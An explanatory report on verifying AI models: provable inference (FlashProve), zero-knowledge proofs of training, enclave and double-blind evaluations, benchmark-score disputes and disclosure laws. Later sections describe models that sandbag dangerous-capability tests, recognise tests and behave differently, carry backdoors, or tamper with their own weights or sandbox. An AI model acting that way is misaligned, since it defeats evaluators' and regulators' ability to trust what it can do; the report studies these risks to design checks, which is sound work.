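Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents a hash-based system called FlashProve. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open 400-billion-parameter model. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that Anthropic says the design offers post-quantum security, which looks more valuable since the cryptographic discoveries announced in December.

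A proof goes through these stages:

1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and is good for about 16 million requests.
2. The user downloads about 6.5 MB of data that goes with the commitment.
3. The provider answers the user's request in the ordinary way and keeps a record of it.
4. Afterwards, separate hardware re-runs the request, records the matrix products, roundings and other operations, and makes a proof from that trace.
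5. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

Each proof covers a request of 1,024 tokens and takes up 18.78 MB. A user without a GPU can check it in about 17 seconds with 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds with a single thread.

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for any given token. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), the fullest account of the technical report outside Anthropic, explains that each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 specialised blocks, called experts, and picks one of them to run alongside another that is always active. FlashProve's trace includes only the experts that ran, so the work grows with the 17 billion active parameters rather than all 400 billion. The proof also shows that the model picked the right expert, without revealing which one.

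The weights take up about 232 GB, far more than the 80 GB on an H100 GPU. FlashProve keeps them in the server's main memory and loads them onto the GPU a piece at a time, so a server with one GPU and about 290 GB of main memory is enough.

A single proof takes about 58 seconds. A batch of 24 takes 223 seconds because the requests share some of the work of checking the weights, and the headline speed of 110 tokens a second comes from batches of this size. Razzaq adds that batches of 64 reach 123 tokens a second, but according to Anthropic's guide they are unreliable on 80 GB cards.

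The earlier record for this model belongs to an open system called VerInf. 孙 gives both sets of results:

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | one DGX Spark | one H100, 24 CPU cores |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Size of proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

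FlashProve is about 900 times faster on one request and over 5,000 times faster in batches. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since a DGX Spark is a desktop machine with about a twelfth of an H100's memory bandwidth. The two systems also didn't prove exactly the same thing. But better hardware can't make a proof 5,000 times smaller, so most of the improvement is probably real.

### Who would pay for it

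Making the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. The lower figure comes from comparing the proving of a batch of 24 requests with running the same requests on vLLM, a standard serving program, on eight H100s. At the highest load Anthropic tested, the multiple was 94. The comparison counts only the stage in which vLLM processes a whole text in one pass. Generating a reply token by token takes more GPU time than processing the same text in one pass, so the multiple might be lower for a service that gives long answers.

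Few providers would accept that much extra computation for every answer, but proving a random sample may be enough. The provider makes each proof after sending the reply, so a user or auditor could pick 0.1% of replies at random and demand proofs only for those. This would add about 7–9% to the provider's GPU time. A provider that substituted another model 3,000 times would be caught with 95% probability, by the formula for replayed training steps. The provider would have to sign every reply when sending it, so that neither side could later dispute its contents. A refusal to supply a proof would have to count as a failure.

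Under such a rule, Moonshot couldn't have proved that Claude's answers came from Kimi's weights. Selective substitution, which Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did, would also be risky, because the provider wouldn't know in advance which replies it would have to prove.

If the proof comes after the reply and an attacker has taken over the server, the user may act on a malicious reply before the proof is due. A later check also can't undo a leak of information that has already happened.

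FlashProve is a research prototype. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

### What each proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, most of which may belong to the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt. A batch of 24 therefore confirmed 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

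A proof that covers only one token is weak evidence of which model answered. If the user asks a yes-or-no question, a cheaper substitute will often begin with the same word as the real model, and the proof for that word would be valid. Users therefore need a proof that covers the whole reply. Anthropic also tested whole-reply proofs and found no measurable increase in proving time. The proving speed was about 39 tokens per second, counting only reply tokens.

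The check also assumes greedy decoding, because it confirms that the token was the model's highest-scoring choice. Commercial services often pick at random among likely tokens, so many of their honest replies would fail. A proof for such a service would also have to cover the random draw, or the provider could choose a token itself and claim it was drawn at random.

Anthropic converted a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights to whole numbers, while the vLLM service in the cost comparison ran an 8-bit floating-point version. The two will usually agree on the next token, but when two candidates have almost the same score, rounding can decide between them, much as it changes a replayed training step. 孙 lists these differences among FlashProve's limits. A provider could avoid the problem by serving exactly the whole-number version. It could instead ask users to accept small mismatches,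 but then a substitute model that gives similar scores might sometimes pass.

A request can be at most 1,024 tokens long, or roughly 800 English words, which is enough for a short question but not for a coding session or a long document. The limit is also awkward for one use Anthropic proposes, proving that a model used at least a million tokens to search a software patch for flaws and found none. One H100 could prove a million reply tokens in about seven hours at 39 tokens a second, but the model could look at only a page or two of code at a time.

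To run the check, the user also needs the model's complete input, including any system prompt. To keep that prompt secret, a provider would need a version of the proof that hides it, perhaps with a separate commitment to the prompt. FlashProve does not keep the model's architecture secret, which could deter some developers of closed models.

### From theorem to running code

Even if a proof system is mathematically sound, an error in the software that checks the proofs could let false ones through. This is a greater concern than usual for FlashProve because Claude helped build it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument.

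FlashProve comes with two programs for checking proofs. The soundness theorem applies directly to the slower one, which is written in Lean. The other is written in C++ and meant for everyday use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the two agreed on every test proof. That suggests ordinary errors are unlikely, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof on which the programs disagree, so both sides in a serious dispute should run the Lean version.

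Anthropic also doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to check that the Lean statements mean what the paper says, and the team supplies an interactive tool to help. A computer can verify that a theorem follows from its definitions even if the definitions are subtly wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics papers, saying that Lean code is an important signal but that readers need to run some tests first if an AI wrote it.

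Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. A bug in D's prover can't make a sound checker accept a false statement, because soundness has to hold against any prover, including a malicious one. However, a bug could break the zero-knowledge property and leak information about D's weights, which is a risk for the provider rather than the user.

### Proving a training step

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover training as well, but each step requires more. Proving an answer takes one forward pass through the model. For a training update, the trainer has to prove that:

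1. the batch came from the committed dataset
2. the model with the current weights made certain predictions on that batch
3. the errors are the differences between those predictions and the true labels
4. the gradient follows from the errors
5. the new weights are the old weights minus the learning rate times the gradient.

The next proof must start from the same new weights. If every step has a proof, a single false step can't go undetected, as it could in a 1% replay, and the auditor never sees the data.

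The list has to be complete. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, found and fixed a checker for linear regression that had left out the third item. Without the fix, a trainer could have proved an update based on errors unrelated to the labels.

The thesis also addresses a gap in ordinary proofs of training, which show that the committed data produced the weights but not whose data it was. Sharma imagines a bank that suspects a fintech company of training on stolen customer records. Giving its records to an auditor might break privacy law a second time. Instead, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training, and the trainer later proves whether each training example is in the bank's set. The auditor learns how much the two sets overlap without seeing either.

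In tests on a public dataset of credit card customers, the protocol identified every record that came from the bank's set and raised no false alarms. The models were tiny, with at most 23 input features, yet each training step took up to three seconds to prove and half a second to check, and produced a proof of about 80 KB.

Sharma identifies one serious unsolved problem. The protocol commits to the training data twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the comparison with the bank's records. Nothing forces the two commitments to contain the same data, so a trainer could train on the bank's records and submit other data for comparison. Even if this were fixed, the comparison would cover only exact copies of the records, as do the proofs of absence for signed datasets.

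*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, surveys what other systems had achieved for larger models by June 2026. The largest model in the survey had 13 billion parameters, and VeriLoRA proved a fine-tuning step on it in about 250 seconds on one GPU. VeriLoRA covers only LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. An earlier system, zkDL, covered full training, but for models with tens of millions of parameters.

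At 250 seconds per step, a million steps would take one GPU nearly eight years. More GPUs could share the work, but a frontier model is far bigger and its developer trains all the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would bring a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

### A design for frontier training

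Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this cost comes from the way researchers have built these systems and that a different design could avoid it. They propose to record the whole run cheaply and prove only selected parts of it. It would work roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to three things: a private specification of the architecture and training procedure, the dataset, and the starting weights.

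   h = H(H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(W₀))

2. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain.
3. A device on the cables between servers independently hashes the traffic.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which freezes it, and only then reveals the random seed that determines what to check.
5. For each selected step, the developer loads the stored weights, re-runs the step on GPUs and feeds the intermediate values into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and proves that it ran them correctly. It checks that the values match the published hashes, and that a random sample of operations on them gives the recorded results.

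The virtual machine would check the same floating-point operations that the GPUs performed, including their rounding, which would avoid FlashProve's problem with whole-number versions. But training must be deterministic so that the re-run matches the original bit for bit. Making it deterministic reduced training speed by 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. With hashing added, the estimated overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is 2–10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Each copy of the weights would take up about 810 GB, so keeping the last 100 steps would need 81 TB, which is modest for a large data centre.

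These figures leave out the overhead of making the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate, but much of that reduction comes from proving only a sample of the run, so the two numbers are for different guarantees.

They support sampling by appealing to the PCP theorem, which lets someone check a proof by reading a few random places in it. But the theorem applies to proofs rewritten in a special form that spreads any error across much of the text. The hashes in this design cover ordinary intermediate values, where one false operation can affect only one place. Sampling could therefore easily miss a single false step, as it could in replay.

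The network device is needed because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without it, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the device and physically installs it. The weaker version uses a network card that signs its own reports, which brings back some of the problems of enclaves. The guarantee therefore depends on physical security as well as mathematics, since somebody still has to get into the data centre and protect the equipment there.

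Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list thirteen open problems. The central engineering problem is working out exactly how the numbers inside the model correspond to the data on the cables, because otherwise the auditor's hashes can't be matched to the developer's. The device also can't monitor traffic between GPUs in the same server. When developers split individual layers across GPUs, the available deterministic settings reduce bandwidth by 64–89%, so someone would have to write new software.

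The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. These are large exclusions, because DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the Llama 4 Maverick model in Anthropic's tests are all mixtures of experts, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that covering these cases would mean adding to the design, not redesigning it, but nobody has built the basic version yet. "Possible" in their title means that they see no fundamental obstacle.

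The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also puts devices on the network, but it treats zero-knowledge proofs more cautiously, as a tentative plan B "if and when they mature". Its first choice is to examine the evidence on isolated machines. These can re-run a computation with close to the normal amount of computing, but the developer has to trust that its secrets won't leak. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that worry if they came to require little enough computing.

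### The weights behind the commitment

Even if these proofs worked perfectly and added no overhead, a user would know that a reply came from the weights behind commitment C, but not who made those weights. A company that had stolen a rival's model could commit to it and generate a valid proof for every answer. The commitment also hides the weights, so a provider could commit to a weak model and advertise it under the name of a strong one. FlashProve reveals the architecture, so users could detect a much smaller model, but not a worse one with the same architecture.

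Something else has to connect C to a name. D can sign C, and an auditor can test the model behind C and publish what it found. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a main attraction of proving which version is running is that users could tell whether it is the version that outsiders evaluated. But everybody has to see the same C, or the provider could show one to the auditor and another to customers.

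A perfect proof of training would also show that certain data and code led to those weights. Like a perfect replay, it would not reveal false labels on the data, earlier training of the starting model, or other runs that nobody recorded. Proofs of inference can't rule out other runs either. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a company's chips are serving users and not training a stronger model, but 孙 notes that the proofs show only that the inference took place, not whether the company was also training.

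A proof also does not make the weights safe. If somebody planted a backdoor in the model before D committed to it, the backdoor is part of the committed computation, and any harmful reply it causes will come with a valid proof.

The same goes for mistakes. If the model overlooks a flaw in a software patch and reports that the patch is secure, FlashProve can prove that the model gave that answer, even though the answer is wrong.

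## What would make an evaluation result checkable?

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular set of weights produced an answer. A user who reads that D's model scored 80% on benchmark B also needs to know that the same weights produced that score, and under what conditions.

An evaluation score depends a lot on the test conditions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the chat-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With its weights rounded to four bits, the model scored 51.4%. Leaving out the answers that the grading program couldn't read raised this to 57.4%. With 16-bit weights on a GPU, the model scored 58.9%.

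Schnabl and colleagues compare these results with a published 66.7% and attribute the gap to the five worked examples in the published test's prompt. But Meta lists 66.7% for the base model, before chat tuning, and 69.4% for the version they ran, so even this careful paper used a score from the wrong weights.

### What a score has to be tied to

Before anyone can check a score, a record has to fix five things:

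1. the weights, by hash, because one name can cover several versions and precisions
2. the test questions, also by hash, because test makers revise them and testers often use only a sample
3. the prompts and the software around the model, including worked examples, sampling settings and tools
4. the grading, meaning whatever turned answers into a score, and the rule for unreadable answers
5. the served model, because the one that answers users may differ from the one tested

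A reader can't tell any of these from the figure "80%" alone. Many testers also describe how they ran the test. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gives the model's name in the API, the sampling settings and the number of attempts per question. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method page of an independent testing firm, includes prompt templates and the instructions for a model that judges whether two answers match. It also lists several versions of some tests, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0.

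Descriptions like these help other people repeat a test, but they don't fully specify it. Google can attach the name "gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview" to new weights, and default settings can change.

A model also rarely reads a question exactly as written, because the testing software wraps it in a template. Bicakci's proposed grant-scoring system separately hashes the submitted document and the cleaned-up text that the model reads. A test record likewise needs one hash of the original question and another of the templated version.

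### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the small AI company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. He described it as a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and reported scores of 89.9% on MMLU and 79.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Within days, Artificial Analysis tested the posted weights and found they did worse on MMLU than the Llama model they supposedly came from. Shumer said something had gone wrong during the upload, posted new files and gave some testers access to a private API. Artificial Analysis got better results through the API, though still below those claimed, and could not tell which weights were behind it.

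Meanwhile, users noticed that one API for the model gave answers like Claude's and seemed to remove the word "Claude" from them. This was a marker, with all the weaknesses described earlier. The low score on the posted files was a verified result, because other people could repeat the test. It showed that the published score did not come from those files, but not whether it came from other files.

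In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published weights, test code and new results. Most of the results were close to the original claims, but the MATH score had dropped to about 70%. Chaudhary traced the difference to a bug in how the test code handled replies from an outside API.

If Shumer had signed a record at the time of the test, with a hash of the weights, anyone could have checked his account of the upload in minutes. The upload was fine if the posted files matched the hash, and otherwise Shumer would have had to produce files that did. His signature alone would not have made the MATH score more accurate, but a hash of the grading code, together with the code itself, would have let other people look for the bug straight away.

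### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. In the announcement, Meta attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version".

Users noticed that the model on LMArena wrote long, cheerful answers full of emoji, while the released model was much terser. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. It also added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, confirming that the two versions performed differently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to voters.

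In this case, the score was genuine because voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, but Meta advertised it alongside a different model. If a signed record had contained the hash of the tested weights, software could have flagged on the first day that the released files didn't match.

LMArena could not have made that record alone if it saw only answers from Meta's servers. Meta would have had to supply the hash and some proof that the hashed weights were producing the answers. FlashProve could in principle provide such a proof, and Anthropic tested it on Maverick.

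### Running the test inside an enclave

Laminator and PAL\*M, described earlier, can already produce a signed record of a model's score. Attestable Audits adds secrecy between the developer and the auditor, and carries the score through to the model that users reach. The procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image, creates a fresh pair of keys and issues a report that ties the public key to the image's measurement.
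3. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts the weights with a key that only the enclave can recover, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single overall score.
5. It signs a record linking the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions to the score. The record goes into a public log.
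6. Later, another enclave serves the model to users. It compares the hash of the weights with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. With each answer it signs a record covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The developer never sees the questions, the auditor never sees the weights, and users see neither, while the regulator knows the test. In the pseudocode for step 5, the signature covers the hashes but not the score, which the enclave publishes separately. This is presumably a slip, since the text describes a record that binds the hashes and the score together, but anyone building the system should fix it, because otherwise someone could attach a different score to a valid signature.

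Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which had no GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three tests and repeated the tests on ordinary machines:

| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
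| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues say that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that is the ratio for the four-core machine without an enclave. By their own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much. A test that takes a million tokens would still cost only $58, but it would run for more than six days, compared with under an hour and a half on the GPU.

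The enclave doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. The three CPU set-ups used the same weights, and the differences between their MMLU scores are small enough to be chance on 500 questions. The 7.5-point drop compared with the GPU comes mainly from the rounded weights and a lower limit on how much text the model could read.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have a smaller, rounded version of its model audited and serve the full one. An enclave would do the rounding and sign a record that the smaller model came from the full one. But users would then have a score for a model they aren't using, and a gap of 7.5 points is too large to ignore.

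Newer hardware largely removes the need for that compromise. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about fivefold, and Asad and Grunseid have since measured slowdowns of only a few percent in well-configured GPU enclaves. The audit still relies on hardware makers, however. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on several makers' enclaves so that readers can choose which to trust. That would make a false score harder to pass off, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and the questions.

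### Proving a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use cryptographic proofs instead of enclaves in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and, for every test question, a proof that the model with that hash gave a certain output. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the outputs with the correct answers and add up the score. Later, a user who doubts an answer can ask for a proof that the same model produced it.

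The weights stay secret, but everyone, including the developer, can see the questions. The simplest version also reveals every output. This lets an auditor look for problems that don't show up in the overall score, such as a face-recognition system that works less well on women, but a developer may dislike it because rivals could train on the outputs. The developer can instead publish only one further proof, which shows that all the others are valid and lead to a certain score, so that outsiders learn only the score.

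South and colleagues tested the method on a range of small models, including these:

| Model | Parameters | Time per proof | Size of proof | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.1 million | 142 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

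Checking a proof took under three seconds in every case. The long proving times are a severe limit because every token a language model writes needs a proof. HumanEval, a programming test that the paper samples, has 164 problems. At 100 tokens per answer, one machine would need about 17 months to prove nanoGPT's results, although many machines could share the work. FlashProve is far faster, even on a much larger model.

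Converting the models to whole numbers shifted some outputs by a few percent. The developer can measure the effect on the test score before making any proofs.

Delaying the proofs also slightly weakens the evidence of which model was served, since a cheaper model might have sent the same answer. South and colleagues respond that enough challenges on varied inputs would make a substitute very hard to hide.

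### Secret questions and secret weights

An outside evaluator who wants to run a secret test on a closed model has usually had to either send the questions through the developer's API and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them, or ask for the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has handed over frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

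In a reported pilot, a model developer and an evaluator ran a test without revealing their private material to each other. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed commercial model. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, supplied unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The test ran inside an enclave with an H100 GPU on Google's cloud. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

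OpenMined is the non-profit that wrote PySyft, the software that coordinates both sides of an evaluation. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier rehearsal, in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material. The model was the long-outdated GPT-2, and the test had five rows.

Encrypting the memory is the easier part. Each side also brings its own code, which may contain trade secrets. Google's code could copy the questions out of the enclave, and the evaluator's code could do the same with the weights. If both programs were public, each side could read the other's. PySyft offers a way to hide parts of them:

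1. Either party starts the enclave. The only extra power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties check the signed report of the software inside.
3. Each uploads its secret material and its code, with the sensitive parts of the code blacked out.
4. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Each party reads what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
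6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on.

Trask and colleagues admit that the pilot fell short of this design in three ways. Gemini depends on Google functions that nobody could add to the approved list in time, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly and compare hashes, because the build uses private signing keys. And Google's own service verified the enclave's report.

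Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company has little reason to help attack the enclave. Here that company, Google, also owned the model under test, which is a conflict of interest. The set-up should still protect well against accidents, such as a log of test questions ending up in next year's training data. It offers much less protection against a deliberate attack by Google, which has physical access to the machines.

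The paper also doesn't connect Google's score to anything users can check. It gives no scores and describes no record linking the tested weights to the Gemini that customers use. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so outsiders have to rely on AVERI's grading. The pilot shows that the two secrets can be used in the same evaluation, and a system like Attestable Audits could supply the missing records.

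An ordinary enclave measurement covers only start-up, so detecting a model that tampered with its own weights or sandbox during a cybersecurity test would require a monitor like EVOLVE's. Trask and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they speculate that such tampering would make the enclave's hash stop matching and halt the machine.

### What this changes for outside evaluators

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for very sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or those run by government bodies. A government institute might have questions about weapons that it could not lawfully send to a company. With a suitable enclave, it could test a closed model on them without first becoming a partner close enough to be trusted with the developer's weights.

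The evaluator can also reuse its questions. A secret test normally loses some of its value each time the evaluator sends it to a developer's API, because nobody can be sure it stayed secret. If the test only ever enters enclaves, the evaluator could use it to compare this year's models with next year's.

The developer can still prevent the test, because it has to agree to load the weights and approve the evaluator's code. That approval requirement could rule out experiments that look inside the model. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Access may become less of an obstacle. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, and asks how to make the results useful.

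Shared rules would reduce the effort of negotiating each test separately. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the first joint guidance from a network of institutes in ten jurisdictions, including Singapore, the UK and the US. AISI is also working with EvalEval, a coalition of researchers, to make benchmark results reproducible (Ghosh, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*, 2026).

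### Test questions in the training data

An attested record can be completely accurate and still support a misleading score. If a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a benchmark and then served that same model, which South and colleagues concede is possible, every hash would match and every proof would pass.

This can also happen by accident, when a developer collects web pages that contain the questions, which researchers call contamination. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of contamination in roughly half of 31 models. They also cite a 2026 study in which the effect on scores grew with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

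Suppose D's model would answer 62% of benchmark B correctly, but has memorized the answers to a share c of the questions. Its score will be

c + (1 − c) × 62%.

If the model has memorized a quarter of the test, it will score 71.5%. To reach the advertised 80%, it would need to have memorized about 47%.

Searching the training record can help detect contamination. With a system like Training Witnesses, an auditor could run an exclusion query for every question, but this would miss paraphrases and translations. Secret questions are a better defence because D cannot collect them. AVERI drew its questions from a reserve that no model had processed, so contamination was very unlikely the first time they were used.

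When an evaluator keeps a test secret, outsiders can't repeat it or judge whether the questions are any good. South and colleagues make this point about private benchmarks, whose results they call "information-free in a vacuum". The evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing a hash of the test now and the questions when it retires them. Anyone could then confirm that these were the questions used, and check them for mistakes.

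### The best of many runs

A developer can also run a test many times and report only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research by Shivalika Singh and others showing that, before Llama 4, Meta tried 27 private variants on LMArena and then published the top scorer. LMArena disputed parts of that research.

Choosing the best variant is a reasonable way to develop a product, but the winning score will be too high on average because the winner was probably also lucky. Suppose 27 variants each have a true accuracy of 80% on a test of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

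√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the best of 27 scores will be about two standard errors too high on average. The developer would report nearly 84% for a model no better than the other 26. An enclave would correctly sign this score because the run took place.

The usual answer is to register the evaluation before running it. The developer or evaluator publishes a commitment to the weights, the questions, the software, the grading rule and the number of runs, and states how the runs will be combined into one score. An independent log dates the commitment. The developer or evaluator must then publish the result whatever it is, and readers treat a missing result as a bad sign. Leading medical journals have similarly refused since 2005 to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients.

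On a public test, D can get around registration by downloading the questions, trying 27 variants on its own computers, and registering only the one that scores best. Running that variant on new questions removes most of the luck from its score, but running it on the same questions may not.

Registration therefore works much better when someone other than D controls the test. If only an evaluator has the questions, D can't practice on them, and the evaluator can count every run and publish the total. LMArena was in a position to count runs, since every private variant had to pass through its website. A public log like the one in Attestable Audits would also reveal repeated runs of the same test, but readers can't tell from a hash whose model it belongs to, so the evaluator would have to record that too.

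### A model that recognises a test

South and colleagues compare a dishonest AI provider to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars reduced their emissions when the software detected an official test. In their example, the provider tests a carefully tuned model and serves a different one, which comparing the two models' hashes would expose. Volkswagen's cars are more like a single model that behaves differently under test. Comparing hashes would not expose that, because the weights are the same and the hashes would match.

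Researchers led by Teun van der Weij showed in 2024 that developers can prompt or train language models to score poorly on tests of dangerous abilities but normally on other tests. An institute that tested such a model would have a genuine record of a misleadingly low score. A model might also recognise a test without being trained to, for example because a list of blunt questions about weapons doesn't look like ordinary use.

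Keeping questions secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but the model may still recognise that they are a test. Evaluators can make this harder by writing questions that resemble real requests, or by checking a sample of the served model's ordinary answers. An attested link between the tested and served models rules out different weights as the cause of any difference in behaviour.

### A test that measures something else

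Schnabl and colleagues also used their toxicity test to compare versions of a model with weights rounded to two, four and eight bits. A separate model judged 2.0% of the two-bit version's answers toxic, 2.4% of the four-bit version's and 2.2% of the eight-bit version's. The two-bit version scored best, but it was also the worst at following instructions on MMLU, where it often failed to give a usable answer. A model that writes less sensibly may have fewer chances to be toxic, and the versions differed by at most two answers out of 500. An enclave could truthfully attest the 2.0%, but a regulator would be wrong to conclude from it that two-bit rounding makes a model safer.

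LMArena's votes measure which answers people like, and those are not always the correct ones. Meta's experimental model did well in the votes, but a signed record of them would not have shown how much the model's style had helped.

To judge what a test measures, readers need to know what the questions are like and how the evaluator graded the answers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian member of the institutes' network, recommends giving people enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. An evaluator can keep its test secret and still publish its grading rules and some similar questions. MLCommons does this for AILuminate by releasing practice prompts and keeping the real ones hidden.

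## What do laws and proposed agreements require developers to prove?

Nearly all the records described so far are voluntary, but laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to disclose some of the same information. The four laws below require written statements or documentation that an authority can inspect, but none requires any cryptographic evidence, even a hash.

| Law | What the developer must produce | Who can check it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
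|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | public summary of training content; documentation of the model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | in force; Commission requesting information |
| California AB 2013 | public summary of training data | no one in particular | none of its own | in force; under challenge in court |
| California SB 53 | safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | state Attorney General, by suing | $1 million per violation | in force |
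| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | the same, plus a yearly audit | independent auditor; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | starts January 2027; audits from 2028 |

### Summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. They fill in a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. For text from the web, they list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much text they took from each. A novelist could learn from this list that D collected pages from a pirate library, but not whether her book was among them.

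Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It covers how they obtained and selected their data, how much computing power they used and how they tested the model. The documentation is far more detailed than the summary, but it is still the developers' own account.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned safety and others copyright and transparency, with particular attention to companies that had not published a training summary. So the Commission is still trying to get the written statement, the weakest form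 of evidence, from some developers. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

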